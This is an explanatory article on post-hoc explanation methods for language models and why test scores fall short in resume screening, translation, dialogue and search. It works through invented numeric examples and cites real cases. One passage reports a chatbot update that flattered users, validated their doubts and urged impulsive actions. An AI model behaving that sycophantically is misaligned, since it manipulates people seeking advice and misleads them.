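# Post-hoc explanations of language models in high-stakes decisions: what they can check and what they cannot prove

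## What is a post-hoc explanation, and how is one computed?

A post-hoc explanation describes why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, and is produced after the model has been trained. For a language model, which learns from large collections of text to label or write text, the explanation may consist of highlighted words, an altered version of the input, a list of training examples or a few sentences of reasons. Demand for explanations comes mostly from uses in which errors can harm people. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) lists translation, dialogue systems, resume screening and search as examples. Developers, auditors and regulators hope that explanations will expose wrong reasoning before a model is deployed, reveal bias, and help people decide when to trust an output. Whether explanations can do this depends on what they measure,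 which differs between methods.

### Classifiers, generators and black boxes

A text classifier takes in a text and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. A resume screener, for instance, may have just two labels, "interview" and "reject". A text generator takes in the text so far and returns a probability for each of the tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. It then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred successive choices. Translation systems, chatbots and search tools that write answers from retrieved web pages all work this way.

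Both are black-box models, meaning that people can observe their outputs but their workings are too complex to follow. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) contrasts them with a decision tree, where every node is a rule that a person can read. Nobody can tell what a node or layer of a neural network stands for just by reading it. GPT-2, a 2019 text generator that is tiny by present standards, has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

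A model can be too complex to understand even when nothing about it is secret. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines can inspect every parameter and may still not know why the model rejected an applicant. If the firm can reach the model only through a provider's programming interface, it sees just the returned text and, with some providers, a few probabilities. The level of access determines which explanation methods a reviewer can use.

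### Post-hoc or readable by design, faithful or merely plausible

Instead of explaining a model afterwards, developers can build one that people can read from the start, which Madsen and colleagues call intrinsic interpretability. Post-hoc methods have practical advantages over this approach. They apply to models already in service, leave performance unchanged, and fit the way industries such as banking already audit finished models. A serious objection is that a model not designed to be explained may have no accurate short explanation. Readable design does not remove this concern, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, someone still has to verify that an "inherently interpretable" model is interpretable. Their example is attention, the internal weights many language models use to combine information from different tokens. Researchers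 treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

Writers define "post-hoc" differently. Lyu and colleagues use it for explanations produced after the prediction, so reasons that a model writes along with its answer count as built in. If the term instead means after training, the reasons an ordinary chatbot gives on request are post-hoc, because nobody redesigned the chatbot to make it readable. The second definition is more useful to a buyer or an auditor, who receives the model already trained.

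Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the whole model. Madsen and colleagues add an intermediate kind that covers everything the model assigns to one label. Most commonly used methods are local. Their results do not show how the model behaves in general, because a word that decides one application may have no effect on the next thousand.

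The most important distinction is between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to look further. The judge also cannot detect the problem by reading closely, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

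Madsen and colleagues classify post-hoc methods on two axes. The first is the form of the explanation, ordered from concrete to abstract: scores for input words, adversarial examples, influential training examples, counterfactuals, sentences in natural language, and rules for the whole model. The second is the information the method uses: inputs and outputs only, the dataset, gradients, or the model's complete internals. They expect more abstract explanations to be easier to understand but to reflect the model less reliably. They acknowledge that the classification is approximate.

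### A worked example

Suppose that an employer screens applications with a classifier, and that one application contains the line "Python developer, captain of women's chess club". (The case adapts a hypothetical from Madsen and colleagues, and all the numbers are invented.) The screener puts the chance of an interview at 0.41. The simplest way to find out which words mattered is to delete them one at a time, query the screener again, and subtract:

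score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here f is the model and x is the input text. The result is an attribution, which scores each word of the input by how much it contributed to the output.

| Word deleted | New chance of interview | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| women's | 0.62 | 0.41 − 0.62 = −0.21 |
| Python | 0.15 | 0.41 − 0.15 = +0.26 |
| chess | 0.40 | 0.41 − 0.40 = +0.01 |

A reviewer would conclude that "Python" raises the applicant's score, "chess" barely changes it, and "women's" lowers it. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, she misses out on an interview because of that one word. Sex is a protected attribute, meaning that the law forbids basing certain decisions on it, so the reviewer has good reason to stop the process and investigate.

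The scores measure how the screener responds to four texts. Because they concern only one application, they do not establish how the screener treats women in general. They also do not establish whether the model reacts to the applicant's sex or to something else about the word, such as its rarity in the resumes of people the firm hired. Deleting one word at a time can also miss a word's effect when the word appears twice. If the line had read "captain of women's chess club and women's football team", deleting either "women's" would leave the other in place. The chance might barely change, in which case both words would score near zero and the reviewer would see no sign of a problem.

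### LIME: many deletions and a straight line

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) addresses the blind spot by deleting words in combination. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the method and tests it with human subjects. LIME is designed to work with any classifier, because it only requires submitting a text and reading the result.

LIME first represents the text as a list with one entry per word, 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. It then sets random groups of entries to 0 to produce a few hundred or a few thousand altered copies of the text, submits each copy to the model, and records the output. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, so a copy missing one word counts more than a copy missing most words. Finally, it fits a linear model to the recorded outputs by multiplying each entry by a score and adding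 the results. Only K words can have a nonzero score, and those K scores are the explanation.

Formally, the explanation of the output for x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², summed over the damaged copies z

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The first term, L, measures how badly g imitates the real model f near x. Here z′ is the row of switches for the copy z, D is a distance between texts (cosine distance in the original paper), and σ sets how fast the weight falls as that distance grows. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity; for text, it is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Solving the problem exactly is intractable, so LIME picks the K words with Lasso, a regression technique that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then computes their scores by least squares.

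With only three words of interest, the screener example is small enough to compute in full. The other words ("developer, captain of … club") stay in place, which leaves eight possible texts. The weights are again invented, but they get smaller with each deletion, as the formula requires.

| Words of interest kept | Chance of interview | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Python, women's, chess | 0.41 | 1.0 |
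| Python, chess | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| women's, chess | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Python, women's | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Python | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| women's | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| chess | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| none | 0.25 | 0.1 |

With K = 2, the best fit is roughly 0.31, plus 0.29 for "Python" and minus 0.18 for "women's", and "chess" drops out. The penalty on "women's" is slightly smaller than the −0.21 from simple deletion because LIME also averages over texts without "Python". The table shows that the applicant has little chance to lose in those cases, and removing "women's" gains her only 0.12 or 0.11. For the full text, the fitted line gives 0.42, while the screener gave 0.41. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users the size of such gaps across the samples as a rough check on the explanation.

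LIME is fast if the model it explains is fast. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples, but about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network. The method's weaknesses follow from its design. It records only which words are present, so it cannot show that a model treats "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" differently because of word order. Its linear approximation may fit the model poorly even for texts close to the one being explained. Someone also has to choose the distance measure, the width σ and the limit K, and none of these has an obviously right setting.

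### Shapley values: averaging over every order

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Applied to text, the members are the words and the winnings are the model's output. Imagine starting from the text with all the words of interest removed and putting them back one by one in random order. Each word changes the output by some amount when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

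φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i. Here n is the number of words, |S| is the number of words in S, and the fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

The table of eight texts has all the numbers needed to compute the value for "women's". In a third of the orders, the word is added first and lowers the chance from 0.25 to 0.14, a change of −0.11. In a sixth it is added after "Python" alone (−0.20), in another sixth after "chess" alone (−0.12), and in the remaining third it is added last (−0.21). The weighted average is −0.16. The same calculation gives +0.305 for "Python" and +0.015 for "chess". The three values add up to 0.16, which is the difference between the chance with none of the words (0.25) and the chance with all three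 (0.41). The simple deletion scores add up to 0.06, which does not match that difference.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used this additivity to argue for Shapley values over the alternatives. They considered every method that explains an output as a sum of one term per feature, a class that includes LIME, and set three requirements. The terms must add up to the model's output. An absent feature must get zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score must not fall. Shapley values are the only scores that meet all three. LIME slightly violated the first requirement in the example above, where it produced 0.42 instead of 0.41.

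The price is computation. Three words make eight texts; twenty words make more than a million. Lundberg and Lee therefore showed how to obtain Shapley values from a regression like LIME's, with no complexity penalty and with a particular weight for a copy that keeps k of n words:

weight = (n − 1) / [ (n choose k) × k × (n − k) ]

This version, Kernel SHAP, can work from a sample of the combinations. It gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the words, whereas LIME gives copies less weight the further they are from the original text.

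The uniqueness theorem determines how to divide up f(S) once f(S) is defined, but it leaves open what the output "without" a word should be, which is the harder question for text. Lundberg and Lee average over the values that a missing feature might have taken. For text, people usually delete the word or replace it with a blank, and Madsen and colleagues warn that the scores then depend on the damaged text still being a valid input for the model. A screener trained on whole resumes may respond oddly to "captain of club", and that response will affect the scores.

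### Gradients and integrated gradients

Someone who holds the model's parameters need not delete anything. A neural network turns each word into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, before it does anything else, and calculus then gives the rate at which the output would change if one nudged those numbers. This rate is the gradient, and one backward pass through the network yields it for every word at once. There are two common ways to boil the vector for a word down to a single score:

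gradient norm: ‖∂f(x)/∂xᵢ‖

gradient times input: xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient's norm measures how sensitive the output is to a word but not the direction of the effect, so "Python" and "women's" might score equally high and the reviewer could not tell whether each word helped or hurt. Multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding gives a signed score.

Plain gradients can give a score of zero to an input that determined the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Confident classifiers often have this problem because their output has levelled off, leaving almost no gradient for the words responsible for their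 confidence.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to choose a baseline b that stands for the absence of information, travel in a straight line from b to the actual input, and add up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable case with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient, one half, by the distance travelled, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If the screener returned 0.30 for the baseline, the scores of the seven words in the example would sum to 0.11. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 points for a translation system, whose output responds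 less smoothly.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline for text in which every embedding is zero. No actual sentence has such embeddings, so the path from the baseline to the real input passes through inputs that the model never receives in use. Others use a sequence of padding or mask tokens instead, and the choice of baseline changes the scores.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both rest on axioms, and both produce attributions that sum to the change in output from the baseline, yet they can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each number half, because the output stays at zero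 until both have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They also offered a proof that integrated gradients are the only method of their type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to it and supply replacement theorems. The axioms narrow the choice of method, but a reviewer still has to decide which notion of contribution she wants to measure.

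Methods also disagree on real classifiers, not just toy functions. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to one classifier and one sentence from a set of film reviews. The gradient norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the classifier had attached a sentiment to actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on which method she used.

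### Edited inputs, training examples and the model's own words

The reviewer can see from the scores that "women's" matters. She can learn more about why by making a counterfactual edit, a small change to the input made to see whether the output changes. If she swaps "women's" for "men's" and the chance rises from 0.41 to, say, 0.61, the applicant's apparent sex is a much better explanation than rarity or awkward grammar. Madsen and colleagues call an edit "counterfactual" only if it also changes the right answer, and "adversarial" if the model's answer changes but the right answer doesn't. By their definition the swap is adversarial, since a women's club and a men's club ought to count alike. Such a swap is also the simplest behavioural test, a check that uses only inputs and outputs.

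Writing good edits by hand takes time, so researchers have automated it. Polyjuice, a generator trained on pairs of original and edited sentences, proposes many fluent variants without using the model under study. The user then keeps the variants that change that model's output most. MiCE uses the model under study to guide the search. It blanks out the words with the largest gradients, has a second language model fill the gaps to suit the opposite label, and repeats until the prediction flips. CREST, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes alongside Polyjuice, also masks part of a sentence and rewrites the masked part. In all three methods, a second model writes the edits, and the kinds of edits it tends to produce limit what the search can find.

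Influence functions look for the cause in the training data. They estimate how the model's loss on the present input, a measure of how wrong the model is there, would change if one training example z had never been in the data:

change in loss on x ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients here are with respect to the model's parameters, n is the number of training examples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Loosely, z matters for x if learning from z moved the parameters in a direction that affects the result on x. For the screener, the top of the list might be past applications that mentioned women's teams and that recruiters turned down, from which the employer could see where the penalty came from and what to remove. The formula assumes the loss has mathematical properties that neural network losses lack. Even so, Madsen and colleagues describe one encouraging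 check on BERT, a widely used text model, in which removing the most influential tenth of the training data and retraining hurt performance more than removing a random tenth. They also estimate that explaining a single output takes about one full pass through the training data.

A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that answer first and give reasons afterwards, systems that give reasons first and base the answer on them, and systems that learn to produce the two together. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, belongs to the second group, although researchers introduced it to improve answers, not to explain them. Self-explanations are the easiest kind to read, but unlike the methods above,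 they are produced without measuring any word's effect on the output. According to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), a self-explanation justifies an output but does not isolate the inputs that influenced it. If a chatbot asked about the applicant wrote that her experience was too narrow, it would take an experiment to find out whether that reason had anything to do with the 0.41.

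### Explaining generated text

Every method so far explains one number, such as the chance of an interview. A model that generates text makes a long series of choices, and each word must fit the grammar, sense and style at once. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show the problem with applying ordinary scores to such a choice. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking", and an ordinary gradient score tends to pick out the word "from". This is correct, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over thousands of other verbs that fit the grammar.

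Their solution is to explain why the model chose one word instead of another. Against "crying", the word that speaks for "barking" is "dog"; against "walking", it is "stop". In its deletion form, the contrastive score for the choice of "he" over "she" is

score of word i = [q(he | x) − q(he | x without i)] − [q(she | x) − q(she | x without i)]

where q is the model's output for the word in question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a generator continuing "The doctor said that" gives "he" a probability of 0.50 and "she" 0.30. Without "that" the figures are 0.30 and 0.10, because many other continuations have become possible. Without "doctor" they are 0.35 and 0.45. An ordinary deletion score for "he" ranks "that" (0.20) above "doctor" (0.15). The contrastive score gives "that" exactly 0 and "doctor" 0.30, and the stereotype comes into view. The gradient version works in the same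 way, with the gradient of the difference q(he) − q(she) in place of the gradient of q(he).

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on sentence pairs in which grammar dictates the answer, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They ranked the words by score and counted how many wrong words came before the one that determines the gender. For GPT-2, the ordinary gradient norm averaged 1.38, worse than the 0.71 for random scores, while the contrastive version averaged 0.47. The improvement is large, but the test assumes that the model relied on the word a grammarian would point to, so it leans towards measuring plausibility.

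Translation raises the same questions, because many languages require a gender that the source text doesn't specify. When a translation system rendered "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today" into French, it had to choose between "il" and "elle" for "it". The contrastive scores in Yin and Neubig's example pointed to the English "vase" and to "nouveau vase", the masculine phrase that the system had already written, which is a good reason to choose "il". Models often choose a gender on weaker grounds. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) found that translation models frequently output the masculine form for a stereotypically male profession even when the sentence contains "she".

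However, subtraction does not always isolate the contrast. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) tested contrastive scores on speech translation. For English to French, it found that the simple difference produced highlights that were almost identical to the ordinary ones (a correlation of 0.93) and did not target the features that carry the speaker's gender. A relative score, with a correlation of only 0.33, targeted those features much better. A reviewer who asks a contrastive question may therefore receive an explanation that is labelled contrastive but barely differs from an ordinary one.

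When people use a model to search or chat over documents, they usually want to know which passage a statement came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attribution: corroborative attribution finds passages that support a statement, while contributive attribution finds passages that caused the model to produce it. If a model misreads a sentence and asserts something false, no passage supports the assertion, but contributive attribution should find the passage that caused the error, which is the one the user needs to see. If the model answered from what it had learned in training, a contributive method should return nothing.

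ContextCite computes the contributive kind much as LIME does. It divides the source material into sentences, removes random subsets, and for each subset computes the probability that the model would still generate the original response. It then converts these probabilities from the 0-to-1 range to an unbounded scale, fits a sparse linear model to them, and uses the coefficients as scores. Sparsity greatly reduces the number of removals needed, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica with 98 sentences of source text, 32 removals were enough, and two sentences accounted for most of the answer.

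### What each method needs

| Method | What it returns | Access it needs | Practical through an interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion scores | A score per word | Inputs and output probabilities | Yes, with one query per word |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | A score per word | Inputs and output probabilities | Yes, but often with hundreds or thousands of queries |
| Gradient scores, integrated gradients | A score per word | The model's parameters | No |
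| Counterfactual edits | A changed input and its output | Inputs and outputs; MiCE also needs gradients | Yes, if a person or a separate model writes the edits |
| Influence functions | A ranking of training examples | Parameters and training data | No |
| Self-explanation | Written reasons | Inputs and outputs | Yes, with one query |
| Contrastive attribution | A score per word for one output over another | Probabilities of both outputs, or gradients | Only if the interface returns those probabilities |
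| ContextCite | A score per source passage | The probability of a fixed response | Only if the interface returns that probability |

The "yes" entries assume that the interface returns a probability. If it returns only "interview" or "reject", the reviewer has to estimate the probability by submitting the same text many times and counting how often each answer appears, which works only if the answers vary between runs. With 200 runs per text, each difference in the screener example would have a standard error of about 0.05. That is small enough to detect the −0.21 for "women's" but too large to distinguish the +0.01 for "chess" from zero.

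Open-ended answers are even harder to explain, because each deletion may change the wording of the reply, and someone has to decide how different two replies are. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for this situation. The uniqueness theorem helps little here because there is no agreed number to divide up.

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) avoids both the cost and the noise by using a smaller open model as a stand-in. The method queries the closed model once, keeps its answer fixed, and uses the open model to compute how probable that answer is as parts of the prompt are removed. Picov and Goru tested it on 50 questions in which people had marked the five most influential words, with GPT-4o mini as the closed model and an eight-billion-parameter open model as the stand-in. Agreement with the marked words, measured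 by F1 (where 1 is a perfect match), was 0.51, compared with 0.37 for an earlier method that queried the closed model throughout. But the marks record what people thought was important, and the scores describe how the open model responds to the prompt. If a closed model used to screen applicants penalises "women's" and the open model does not, the explanation will not reveal the penalty.

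## Why is a good test score not enough for high-stakes uses?

Explanations take queries, computing time and a reviewer's attention, so a buyer may fairly ask what they add to an ordinary test. Developers normally train a model on part of their labelled data and report the share of the remaining examples that it gets right. A resume screener may not be ready for use even if it matches experienced recruiters' decisions on 95 out of 100 resumes. The best-known argument for this comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), and Madsen and colleagues base their case for explaining language models on it.

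### The incompleteness argument

Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanation to what they call incompleteness. People cannot write down everything they want from a model, so they cannot fully train or test for it either. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. A test score measures only the requirements that someone has turned into a number, on the cases that someone has collected.
2. Some uses carry further requirements that nobody can state in full. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or every kind of unfairness it might have learned.
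3. A model can therefore score well and still violate a requirement that nobody thought to measure.
4. A person who sees the reasons for an output can recognise a bad reason without having listed it in advance.
5. Explanations can therefore expose failures that test scores miss.

A high overall score can hide poor accuracy on a small group. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 applications mention a women's organisation, and that the screener is right on 95% of the other applications but only 60% of these. Its overall accuracy is about 94%, one point lower than if it were 95% accurate on all applications. A reviewer who computes the accuracy for those 300 will see the problem, but she first has to suspect that she should check that group.

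A bigger test set reduces uncertainty, but it does not fix incompleteness. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of uncertainty is a missile's estimated position, which may be imprecise, but engineers can calculate by how much. Likewise, 90% accuracy on 1,000 resumes has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way, and testing on more resumes will shrink it. But if the "right answers" are the decisions of recruiters who marked women down, a bigger test set will only give a more precise estimate of how well the model agrees with those recruiters.

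*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that people want explanations when test scores do not reflect the harm that errors can do in use. It cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The prediction was correct for the hospital records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. Measuring accuracy on those records could not have revealed the danger, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have recognized it.

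Doshi-Velez and Kim say a system needs no explanation if its errors have no serious consequences, or if people have studied and validated it so thoroughly in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections. They include aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that need no explanation, even though the stakes are very high. Explanation is needed when the stakes are high and nobody can specify the task properly.

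Step 4 is the weak step because it assumes that the explanation is faithful and that its reader will recognize a bad reason. Neither assumption follows from the fact that metrics leave gaps.

### Four motives that do not always agree

Madsen and colleagues give four reasons for wanting explanations: ethics, safety, accountability and scientific understanding. Ethics concerns whether a model's behaviour fits common moral values. Fairness metrics help with this, but they often need a finite list of protected attributes, which will probably leave something out, so someone such as an ethics review committee has to read the explanations and judge the model's behaviour. Safety means that the model performs as expected in use, where conditions differ from any test. Accountability means establishing why a model erred after it fails, which some laws now require. Scientific understanding includes helping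 researchers form hypotheses about a model and helping developers debug it.

Lipton found the literature's motives for interpretability "diverse and occasionally discordant". His main example is trust. If trust means confidence that a model is usually right, a test score is enough and an explanation is unnecessary. But trust can also mean feeling at ease with a model, and an explanation can produce that feeling without improving the model. Developers who tune explanations until users are satisfied may therefore produce plausible but misleading ones. Lipton points out that people also give such explanations in hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has disguised discrimination by race or sex.

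Accountability can also conflict with safety. Lipton notes that borrowers can raise their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits, even though this doesn't make them more able to repay. When a lender tells applicants more precisely which factors count, such manipulation becomes easier and the score becomes a worse predictor of repayment.

None of this refutes the incompleteness argument, but it does mean that no one can check the requirement "the model must be explainable" until someone specifies which question the explanation should answer and for whom. That question changes from one use to the next.

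### Translation

Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month and has more than a billion monthly users, according to company figures reported in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). Machine translations also appear in legal cases. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) discusses a British immigration tribunal that had to consider a witness letter translated with ChatGPT, and how much such a document should count as evidence.

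The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) describes a man whom police arrested because a machine had translated his innocent greeting as a threat. The blog represents a profession that competes with these systems, and it gives few details, but the case shows that the speaker bears the consequences of such an error even though other people chose to rely on the translation. Average quality scores hide such errors because they count an invented threat no more heavily than a clumsy phrase about the weather. Experts told Colliander that the errors that matter are also harder for readers to find when the text sounds more natural.

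When a system translates a greeting as a threat, an explanation would have to be contrastive, showing which words of the original made it choose the threat over the greeting. A useful one would point to two or three words that a police officer could check with someone who speaks the language before making an arrest.

### Dialogue

In the spring of 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In late April, OpenAI released an update that made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. People seeking deeply personal advice were the most exposed, and the company later admitted that it had not made this use a primary focus.

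OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing failed to stop the release of a sycophantic model. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, and the user trial was misleading because flattery tends to win users' approval. Part of the cause may have been a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

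When a model agrees with a user, an explanation has to show whether the model did so because of the facts in the message or because the user plainly wanted agreement. Either reason produces the same answer, and that answer will often be correct.

### Resume screening

The use of screening software is harder to count than searches or translated words. Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union told Reuters that candidates might never know an employer was using it. Her remark appears in Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which made the standard example public and drew on five people familiar with the project.

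In 2014, a team at Amazon began building a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, to recognise some 50,000 terms from past resumes. The training data covered ten years of resumes, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool's ratings for technical jobs favoured men. The tool penalised resumes containing the word "women's", marked down graduates of two women's colleges, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

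This case shows how a good test score could hide a bias. People often cite it as an example of that happening, but Dastin reports no test score, and his sources said that other data problems led the tool to recommend unqualified people almost at random. If a developer grades a model against past hiring decisions that favoured men, the model gains accuracy by learning that preference. This harms women who apply, and they cannot detect the preference from a single rejection.

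To repair the model, Amazon needed to know more than that "women's" lowered the score. The most important question was what else in a resume could act as a proxy for sex once that word no longer counted, and few people would have guessed that "captured" could.

### Search

Google processes more than 5 trillion searches a year, and since 2024 it has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary results. A Guardian investigation found that one summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods (*Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation*, OECD incident monitor, 2026). Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this advice "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous (*'We work to make broad improvements'*, Tom's Guide). Another summary gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for the patient's age, sex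 or ethnicity.

These errors are documented, but any injuries that followed are much harder to trace. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) argues that when such guidance harms someone, no record of it exists outside the platform, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences.

Google responded to the investigation by telling The Guardian that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews are factual and helpful, according to Search Engine Journal. That may well be true, but it offers little reassurance to a cancer patient, because errors that are rare across all searches may be common in searches about one diagnosis.

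Accuracy can improve while the support for answers gets worse. The startup Oumi ran 4,326 factual questions through Google for the New York Times, and The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reports the findings. Between October 2025 and February 2026, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose linked pages did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Google objects that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble real searches, and Oumi graded the answers with an AI system that can make mistakes. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes a different analysis, which counted individual claims instead of whole answers and found that one in nine lacked support in the cited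 source.

A user who gets medical advice from a model needs to know which passage led to that advice and whether the passage was about patients like her. The links beneath a summary do not establish either. For example, someone asked Google when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The summary linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him, but included the claim that there was no record of his induction.

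### Why not use a model that people can read?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that test scores are insufficient but argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. She considers it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes predicts reoffending equally well.

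Rudin also thinks that post-hoc explanations must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader cannot tell which ones. Even perfect agreement would prove little about how the model reaches its predictions. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation can use race to reproduce the scores of a system that does not use it.

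This last point is correct and applies fully to text. The argument about unavoidable error holds only for explanations that approximate the whole model, or a region of its behaviour, as LIME does. It does not apply to the statement that deleting "women's" raised one applicant's chance of an interview, which is incomplete but true, and is not an approximation.

The proposal to replace black boxes with readable models is hard to apply to language. Rudin says her claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a defendant's age, but sentences do not come in that form. Madsen and colleagues reply that readable models are usually specific to one task, hard to produce and rare in industry. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that a linear model with enough inputs is no more readable than a network. A person could look up the weight of "women's" among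 Amazon's 50,000 terms, but could not hold the whole list in mind. Even *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), written by researchers sympathetic to readable models, lists disentangling neural networks so that their internal parts correspond to recognisable concepts among the field's open challenges.

For translation, open-ended dialogue and written search answers, a buyer who insists on a readable model is in practice choosing not to use a competitive one, which is sometimes the right decision. Resume screening is different, because an employer can reduce a resume to a few fields, such as licences held and years of experience, and score them with a rule that fits on a page. A language model that extracts the fields can still make mistakes, but a person can check each field against the resume. Rudin's objection therefore holds for screening, and an employer who prefers a black box should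 have to show what benefit the extra complexity brings.

### Why not test behaviour instead?

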